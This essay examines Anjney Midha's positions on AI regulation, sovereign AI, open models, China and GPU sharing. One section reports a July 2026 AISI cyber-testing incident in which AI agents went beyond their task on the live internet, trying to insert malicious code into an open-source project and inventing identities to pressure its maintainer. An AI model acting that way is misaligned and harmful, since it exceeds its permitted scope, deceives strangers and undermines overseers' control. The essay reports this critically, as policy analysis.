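Anthropic disagreed with Midha, its early investor. In August it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Anthropic (2024) expected the burden on companies like it to be manageable, and liked the requirement to publish safety plans and be honest about them. It worried about the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm occurred. It also criticized the bill's supporters for paying too little attention to collateral damage until late in the process.

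Midha said the bill had "blindsided" founders and investors. Wiener said he had published an outline the previous September to get comments from startups, investors and others. Both accounts could be true, since few founders read outlines of state bills.

### Targeting misuse

Midha offered lawmakers three principles: target misuse rather than models, put AI security before AI safety, and accelerate open source. He used "security" to mean defending against people who use AI for phishing, deepfakes and misinformation, and "safety" to mean concern about models doing harm on their own, which he considered largely science fiction. He wanted the government to spend more on defensive AI and on catching attackers.

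These principles assume that models are neutral. Midha compared models to databases. Mensch had made the argument more fully in their 2023 interview. Midha and colleagues quote him as saying that a language model is like a programming language, that application makers can use it for good or bad purposes, and that there is no point in regulating "a mathematical tool".

A programming language never refuses to run a virus, though, whereas developers train their models to refuse some requests and choose which ones. Even if models were neutral, there could still be reason to regulate them. Governments license dynamite, although it is useful in quarries. Lee's opposing example is the truck. A terrorist can turn one into a bomb, but nobody asks its maker to certify that this won't happen. The case for regulating a technology depends on how much harm it makes possible, how useful it is, and whether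 its maker can reduce the harm at a reasonable cost.

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the law should both punish people who use AI to do terrible things and require developers to reduce the risk where they reasonably can. He added that some critics who wanted rules for applications were also opposing those rules.

Sexual deepfakes are a good test of Midha's approach, because the misuse is easy to define. The EU has banned "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying"). These apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban depends on what an app does, as Midha would want. A compute threshold like California's would not have covered these apps, since image generators need far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

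The authorities can act against a company that sells such an app, but they can do much less about someone who downloads an open image model, removes its safeguards and makes the pictures at home. The police may catch that person, though usually after the pictures have spread. Developers can make this harder before release, as Black Forest Labs tried to do with FLUX.2, but a law that only punishes misuse gives them no legal reason to do so.

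### Models that misbehave

In 2024 Midha thought it "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction or turn into Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. No model has done either, but in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident of the kind he dismissed.

AISI was testing how well AI agents could hack, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July. The institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented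 online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

The conditions were unusually permissive, and the agents had been given a hacking task. The incident provides little evidence about weapons of mass destruction. But Midha used that unlikely case to dismiss safety concerns in general, and that argument no longer holds. His policy also doesn't address this kind of incident, because it targets malicious users and there were none. The testers wanted the agents to solve a challenge, and the agents attacked a stranger's project along the way.

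Some of Midha's later remarks fit badly with his 2024 position. In June 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that companies or governments could "weaponize" preference tuning, which trains a model on what people like, faster than humanity is prepared for. He agreed that it was a very powerful way to get people addicted to AI products. He was thinking mainly of short videos and the Chinese government, but the danger he described comes from how a developer trains a model, which makes it hard to call that model neutral.

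In 2026 he told Latent Space that if he started a new department at Stanford he might call it the Department of Alignment, and that alignment is a hard problem. He mostly meant getting investors, founders and engineers to work toward the same goals, whereas AI researchers use the word for getting models to do what people intend. He also praised Anthropic for taking safety seriously from the start, partly because a bug in important work could have exposed it to "massive" liability. If so, the risk of liability for model developers encouraged the caution he admires.

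Midha's tone has changed more than his policy position. He now talks about some risks from training and respects a company that worries about other risks, but he did not withdraw his call for zero liability in either interview.

### The laws that followed

In 2025 Midha campaigned against New York's RAISE Act, another bill on frontier models. Nolan (2025), in *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*, quotes him saying that researchers should not spend their time "navigating 50 different pieces of legislation". This objection differs from the one he made to SB 1047. A single federal law on models would address it, though Midha would presumably oppose that too.

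After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown rule, compulsory audit or ban on releasing risky models. It keeps the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that Midha had called "completely flawed". But its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which partly addresses his concern for startups.

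New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, which would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. The New York law is due to take effect in January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. So far the two states' laws seem less of a patchwork than Midha feared.

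Midha predicted that SB 1047 would drive most startups out of California and crush open-source research in the United States. Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither prediction can be checked. Wiener doubted the first because the bill applied to companies that did business in California, wherever they were based, and because opponents had said the same about the state's 2018 privacy law. SB 53, which Newsom later signed, is only a weak test because it requires much less. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Nvidia, another Californian company, began releasing its open-weight Nemotron 3 models three months after the signing.

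The federal government has taken the toughest action against models. In October 2025 Midha credited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan with clearing the way for American developers. The following June an executive order set up a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" describes all this as licensing in practice, although the order says it is not licensing.

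Under SB 1047, developers would have known in advance which models were covered. They would have decided for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, and answered to the courts afterwards. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework. The administration can also make a company withdraw a model only if the model is closed. If Anthropic had published its model's weights, the order to withdraw the model would have come too late.

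## Sovereign AI, computing power and competition with China

In June 2025, a year before the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its models, Midha described much the same risk on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that if a country's hospitals or armed forces depend on a model that runs abroad, another government can switch it off. He thought a country could accept that risk for entertainment but not for defence or health care. This is one of his reasons for wanting "sovereign AI". He likes to open meetings with policymakers by asking what they mean by the term, because he says five people will give five different answers.

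### Two kinds of control

Company IT chiefs mostly use "sovereign AI" to mean control over where their AI systems run and whose law applies there. Midha's main example is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from American cloud companies even if it is stored abroad. He said the US government has "total access", which is an exaggeration, since the authorities need a warrant or another legal order for particular data. But he is right that a data centre in Europe doesn't solve the problem if an American company runs it. That same month, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities.

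When prime ministers talk about sovereign AI, they more often mean control over the values a model carries. Midha calls models "cultural infrastructure" because they absorb values from their training data, and developers add more when they teach a model what to refuse. In *主權AI*, Roger's Note's Chinese translation of Midha's May 2025 a16z episode, fellow panellist Guido Appenzeller says a pupil may lose marks for mentioning a historical fact if a model grades the essay and its developer left that fact out of the training.

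A country can have either kind of control without the other. If Brazil runs DeepSeek's model on servers in São Paulo, it controls the servers but starts with a Chinese company's choices about what the model should say. An American company could train a model to suit Brazilian values and still have to answer to American courts. Governments can also use control over values for censorship. Midha condemns China for authoritarian rule, but he says little about what Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates might do with models of their own.

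a16z's summary of his March 2025 episode with Huang and colleagues says that every country must "take ownership of its digital intelligence". All three speakers stood to gain if countries agreed, since Huang sells chips and the other two had stakes in Mistral.

### What a country like Brazil could do

Few countries can train a leading model from scratch. Midha calls those that can "hypercenters". He calls places with almost no AI chips "compute deserts", according to Buteau's *Lessons from Anjney Midha*. Labenz, who hosted Midha on The Cognitive Revolution, suggested Brazil as a case in between.

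Midha thinks such a country should find a partner for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, ideally one that releases its weights. The country would then collect texts that record its language and culture and turn them into tokens for further training, which he considers the most neglected part of sovereign AI. A local company would adapt the model for hospitals, banks and the armed forces, and the most important services would run in domestic data centres.

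The extra training is cheap. Suppose Brazil takes a model with 70 billion weights, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and adds 100 billion tokens of Brazilian text. By the 6 × N × D rule,

original training ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Brazilian training ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹¹ = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP

Brazil does less than 1 percent of the computation. Its share costs about $42,000 at the mid-2024 price of roughly $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. Collecting that much good text and hiring people who know how to use it would cost far more.

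Labenz proposed a simpler plan in which Brazil would collect the same texts and give them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since those companies want data and would use it. He was fairly confident that for at least two to five years a Brazilian company's model would serve Brazilians worse than the leading closed models would.

Midha agreed that Brazil should not attempt pretraining yet. But he thought a local company would be better at the last stage, because it knows its customers and can judge answers to questions with no single right answer. He added that ChatGPT spoke Hindi, his native language, like an American tourist.

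The Hindi example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI has good commercial reasons to improve its models' Hindi for hundreds of millions of speakers, and Indian data of the kind Labenz had in mind would help. Midha's better reason is that a company with the weights can change a model in ways an API doesn't allow.

He also expects local companies to learn the harder work over time, as Indian carmakers did from Suzuki. He dates that partnership to the 1990s, but it began in the early 1980s. Labenz doubted the comparison because a factory has to build every car, while copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Midha replied, correctly, that running and updating models is continuous work. This is also the work a country can most easily learn from an open model.

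A country can use both open and closed models, as Labenz said. He asked Midha whether a much newer closed model or an older open one with good local training would be better in Hindi. The answer depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### How far behind open models are

Midha said they were very close. "It took 26 days to go from o1 to DeepSeek R1," he told Labenz, repeating a number from the May episode. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known model to reason at length before answering, and R1 was DeepSeek's open-weight rival. The release dates don't match his number. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the preview and 46 days after the full model. DeepSeek previewed its own model in November, 69 days after OpenAI's preview, but without releasing the weights.

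His larger point still holds despite the mistake. He was responding to experts who, he said, had told Congress that China was five or six years behind, and all of these figures are far from that.

Midha put the gap between open and closed models at "roughly 6 months or less". Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one score, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch was comparing countries, but nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed, so its estimate is a fair guide to the gap Midha described. He was a little optimistic. A seven-month lag makes little difference to a hospital that wants to summarise letters, but it could matter a lot to a bank whose attackers use the newest models.

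By October 2025 he was worried about who made the open models. At the Fortune Global Forum in Riyadh he said that, apart from Mistral's models and some small American ones, open source was "really China's game right now". He was overlooking gpt-oss-120b, a fairly large open-weight model that OpenAI had released in August, which Nolan mentions in the same article. He also said that open source had accelerated the geopolitical race, and that it was not going well for the United States and its allies. But he expected the West to recover, with a wave of American open-weight models within three to five months.

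Midha was right that a wave of American open models was coming, but they have not taken the lead from China. The nonprofit Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November, Nvidia's first Nemotron 3 model followed in December, and in January a small company called Arcee AI released Trinity Large, with 400 billion weights. Chinese developers were just as busy, however, and one American startup, Prime Intellect, built its new model on a Chinese one. The next open model to frighten investors was Kimi K3, released by Moonshot AI in Beijing in July 2026. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* describes it as near the frontier and much cheaper.

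For Brazil, the best free model to build on may well be Chinese. Further training can remove many of a model's political refusals, as the search company Perplexity showed with R1 in early 2025. Midha's other worry is harder to rule out. He said in the May episode that a model from a hostile country might write code that secretly opens a way into the user's systems, and that ordinary tests could miss it. Huang told Axios that this fear of a "backdoor" is a misconception, because companies can modify the models and run them in isolation. Isolation protects against a model that sends data abroad, but less well against code with a backdoor that people later copy out and use.

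### A Marshall Plan on American chips

Midha proposes a "Marshall Plan for AI", in which US allies would own their models and run them on American chips. His favourite example is Mistral Compute, a French data-centre project that uses Nvidia's chips. He argues that if the United States doesn't help its allies build such projects, China will.

"Marshall Plan" is a misleading name for Midha's proposal, which may be a good deal for both sides but is closer to an export policy than to aid. Midha credited companies such as General Electric and General Motors with financing Europe's reconstruction, but the original plan was mainly a government programme, which provided about $13 billion, mostly as grants. In his version, the allies pay. He told Labenz that Gulf countries must match every data centre they build at home with an equal investment in the United States, and he counted this among the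 benefits to America.

It also offers only partial independence. Chips that a country already owns keep working if relations with Washington worsen, which is an advantage over a closed model that can be withdrawn overnight. (Labenz had heard a rumour that some Gulf deals included a remote off switch, but could not confirm it.) But the country will need replacements within a few years, and the US government can refuse to license them. Midha knows this can happen, since he complained that the Biden administration had left Gulf countries unsure of their supply.

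Labenz also pointed out that a huge data centre in the desert is easy to hit with a missile. Midha replied that the risk was no greater than for other national assets, and that the most sensitive work could fit inside an ordinary-looking building. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. Those were ordinary commercial sites, like most of the places where a country would run its AI.

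### Huawei and export controls

Midha sees Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, as the rival, and he blames American export controls for its progress. He argued that China would have kept depending on American chips without the controls, but now the Chinese state is backing Huawei, which "wasn't even in the game" before.

This history is too simple. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei launched a large AI training chip in 2019. In 2020 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best chips. The controls probably did push Chinese customers towards Huawei, but they also limited how many good chips the company could make.

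Midha's forecasts have been more accurate for inference than for training. He expected Huawei's Ascend chips to run reasoning models of 2025 quality by the end of that year, and Huawei's cloud service had been offering DeepSeek's R1 on them since February. He thought it would take three to five years before the chips could be used for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, run into technical problems and used Nvidia's instead.

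Labenz asked whether Huawei had any chips to export. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China, while Nvidia was selling millions. Midha accepted that a Huawei data centre in the Gulf might be three to five years away, but said that whoever built first would decide the next thirty years.

His own later work gives reasons to doubt that. He told Latent Space in 2026 that MatX, a chip startup, had designed its product to fit into any site planned for Nvidia's chips, and AMP's software is supposed to let researchers ignore which chips they are using. If chips are becoming that easy to swap, a first contract limits a buyer's later choices much less.

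Midha would prefer to sell the best American technology to everybody, "including the Chinese". President Trump moved partway towards this in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

Midha also argues for openness on the grounds that closed models' weights are likely to be stolen. He told Labenz that no American lab can reliably protect its weights, and that "if China wants the weights, they're getting the weights right now". In his view, a country that relies on keeping them secret is therefore fooling itself. In the May episode, he recalled that even the Manhattan Project, with its scientists isolated at Los Alamos, had spies.

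As evidence, Midha said that people had taken designs for Google's AI chips to China. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets about its chips and data centres. The case shows that insiders can take valuable files, but the files Ding took were not model weights.

Even if China has the weights, that is very different from everybody having them. The Soviet Union used what its spies learned and tested a bomb in 1949, but it did not give the design to every government and terrorist group. A spy agency with a stolen model has good reasons to keep it to itself. Publishing the weights gives them to people no spy agency would help, including the ones critics of open models worry about most. So the risk of theft weakens the case for closing a model only to keep it from China, but not the case for closing it to keep it from criminals. The risk is also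 a reason to improve security.

Midha added in the May episode that where a model runs matters more than where its weights are stored. He has a point, since a thief needs many chips to offer a stolen model to millions of users, but that need is also one of the best arguments for the chip controls he dislikes.

Chinese developers can learn from closed models without stealing their weights. In distillation, they train their own model on a stronger model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration was examining Chinese models for stolen American technology and considering sanctions. He cited "watermarks" of American models inside Chinese ones.

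These accusations count somewhat against Midha's claim about theft, because a company that had Claude's weights would hardly need thousands of fake accounts to question it. If Chinese open models are close behind partly because they learn from closed American ones, as the accusations suggest, the seven-month gap could widen when the Americans cut off access.

In his April 2026 interview with 20VC, Midha proposed a joint defence against distillation, which he called an "iron dome for inference" after Israel's missile shield. Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic* describes it as a shared proxy that all queries to leading Western models would pass through, so that it could detect distillation and respond. In Video Highlight's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, the plan seems looser, with companies sharing information about attacks. For now, founders exchange information in group chats.

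The looser plan would fit better with sovereign AI. With a shared proxy, a French hospital that left Microsoft to avoid American access might send its queries through a system it shares with American companies.

Neither plan can protect an open-weight model, because anyone can run it privately and collect as many answers as they like. In May 2025 Midha had listed distillation by outside developers as a benefit of open release. He can hold both views if his concern is the developer's consent, so that Mistral may give its models away and Anthropic may refuse. But an iron dome is only worth building if keeping a model's abilities from China is possible and useful, and his argument from theft suggests that it is neither. Huang told Axios that distillation is "fundamental to intelligence", and that companies should face consequences for breaking contracts or violating privacy.

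### AMP's compute grid

Sovereign models and independent labs both need GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, and Midha now argues that the industry wastes many of the ones it has. Podcast Digest quotes him as saying, "We're not in an AI bubble, we're in a GPU wastage bubble." He also names data, capital and culture as bottlenecks, and sometimes ranks culture first, but AMP's main business is reducing GPU waste.

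Labs waste computing power because of the way they rent chips. They sign long leases and pay around the clock, but their needs vary a lot. Researchers run small experiments until one works, and then the lab suddenly wants every chip it can get, so it leases enough for its busiest weeks. Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash* gives AMP's estimate that independent labs leave 30 to 40 percent of their computing power idle.

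AMP gathers computing capacity from several cloud companies and owns no data centres or chips itself. It guarantees each lab a basic amount and lets labs use more when others need less. Midha modelled this on PJM, which coordinates the electricity grid in much of the eastern United States.

Suppose two labs each need 100 chips for three weeks out of four, and 300 in the fourth. Leasing separately, they need 600 chips in total and use half of them on average. If their busy weeks never coincide, they can share 400 chips and use 75 percent of them on average. AMP can run inference on the idle chips.

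Midha gave Weisenthal and Alloway these figures for the share of chips in use:

| Where | Chips in use |
|---|---|
| Average data centre outside the biggest companies | Under 70 percent |
| Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis | Under 60 percent |
| Some labs before joining AMP's grid | 50 to 60 percent |
| The same labs on the grid | Close to 95 or 96 percent |
| Google | About 99 percent |

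Midha's cofounder Sebastian helped build Google's system for sharing chips among its teams. Midha said Google would treat 96 percent as a major outage, though on Latent Space he put the figure at 95. AMP's grid is not far from a major outage by either standard, but it would still be a large improvement for a startup.

His price claim is less convincing. He said that waste raises the real price of a chip from the advertised $2.50 an hour to between $25 and $28, and that labs on the grid pay only the $2.50. But

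real price = advertised price ÷ share of capacity used

At 60 percent use, the real price is $2.50 ÷ 0.6 = $4.17. To reach $25, a lab would have to use only 10 percent of what it pays for. Midha's figure makes more sense if it includes waste inside each chip. Even a busy chip spends much of its time waiting for data, and Midha said that Colossus 2's chips did less than 11 percent of the arithmetic they theoretically could. The best labs manage 60 to 70 percent. Sharing chips doesn't reduce that kind of waste, because each lab has to fix it through better engineering. If AMP raises use from 60 to 95 percent, the price falls from $4.17 to $2.63, a saving of 37 percent compared with the 90 percent he described.

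Sharing computing power also works less well when everyone needs it at once. Midha's example from the history of electricity is a steel factory that needs extra power at night and a shoe mill that needs it by day, but AI labs' demand is more likely to peak at the same time. He told Latent Space in June 2026 that AMP had expected spare capacity by the end of the year, but that in six weeks it was "all gone". He wanted a permanent base of 1.2 gigawatts, which he equated to about $40 billion of cloud spending, and had not yet secured all of it.

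AMP invests in some of the labs it supplies, whereas PJM doesn't own the factories that use its electricity. The labs AMP invests in get computing at cost, and AMP resells the rest at "a modest profit", according to Sources. This helps the labs Midha has chosen, but a rival lab might hesitate to depend on AMP during a shortage.

Governments may hesitate too, because the grid saves money by sending work wherever there is spare capacity, and a ministry that wants sovereign AI needs to know exactly where its data go. If it keeps all its work in the country, it has to build enough capacity for its own busiest hours and pay for chips that sit idle the rest of the time.
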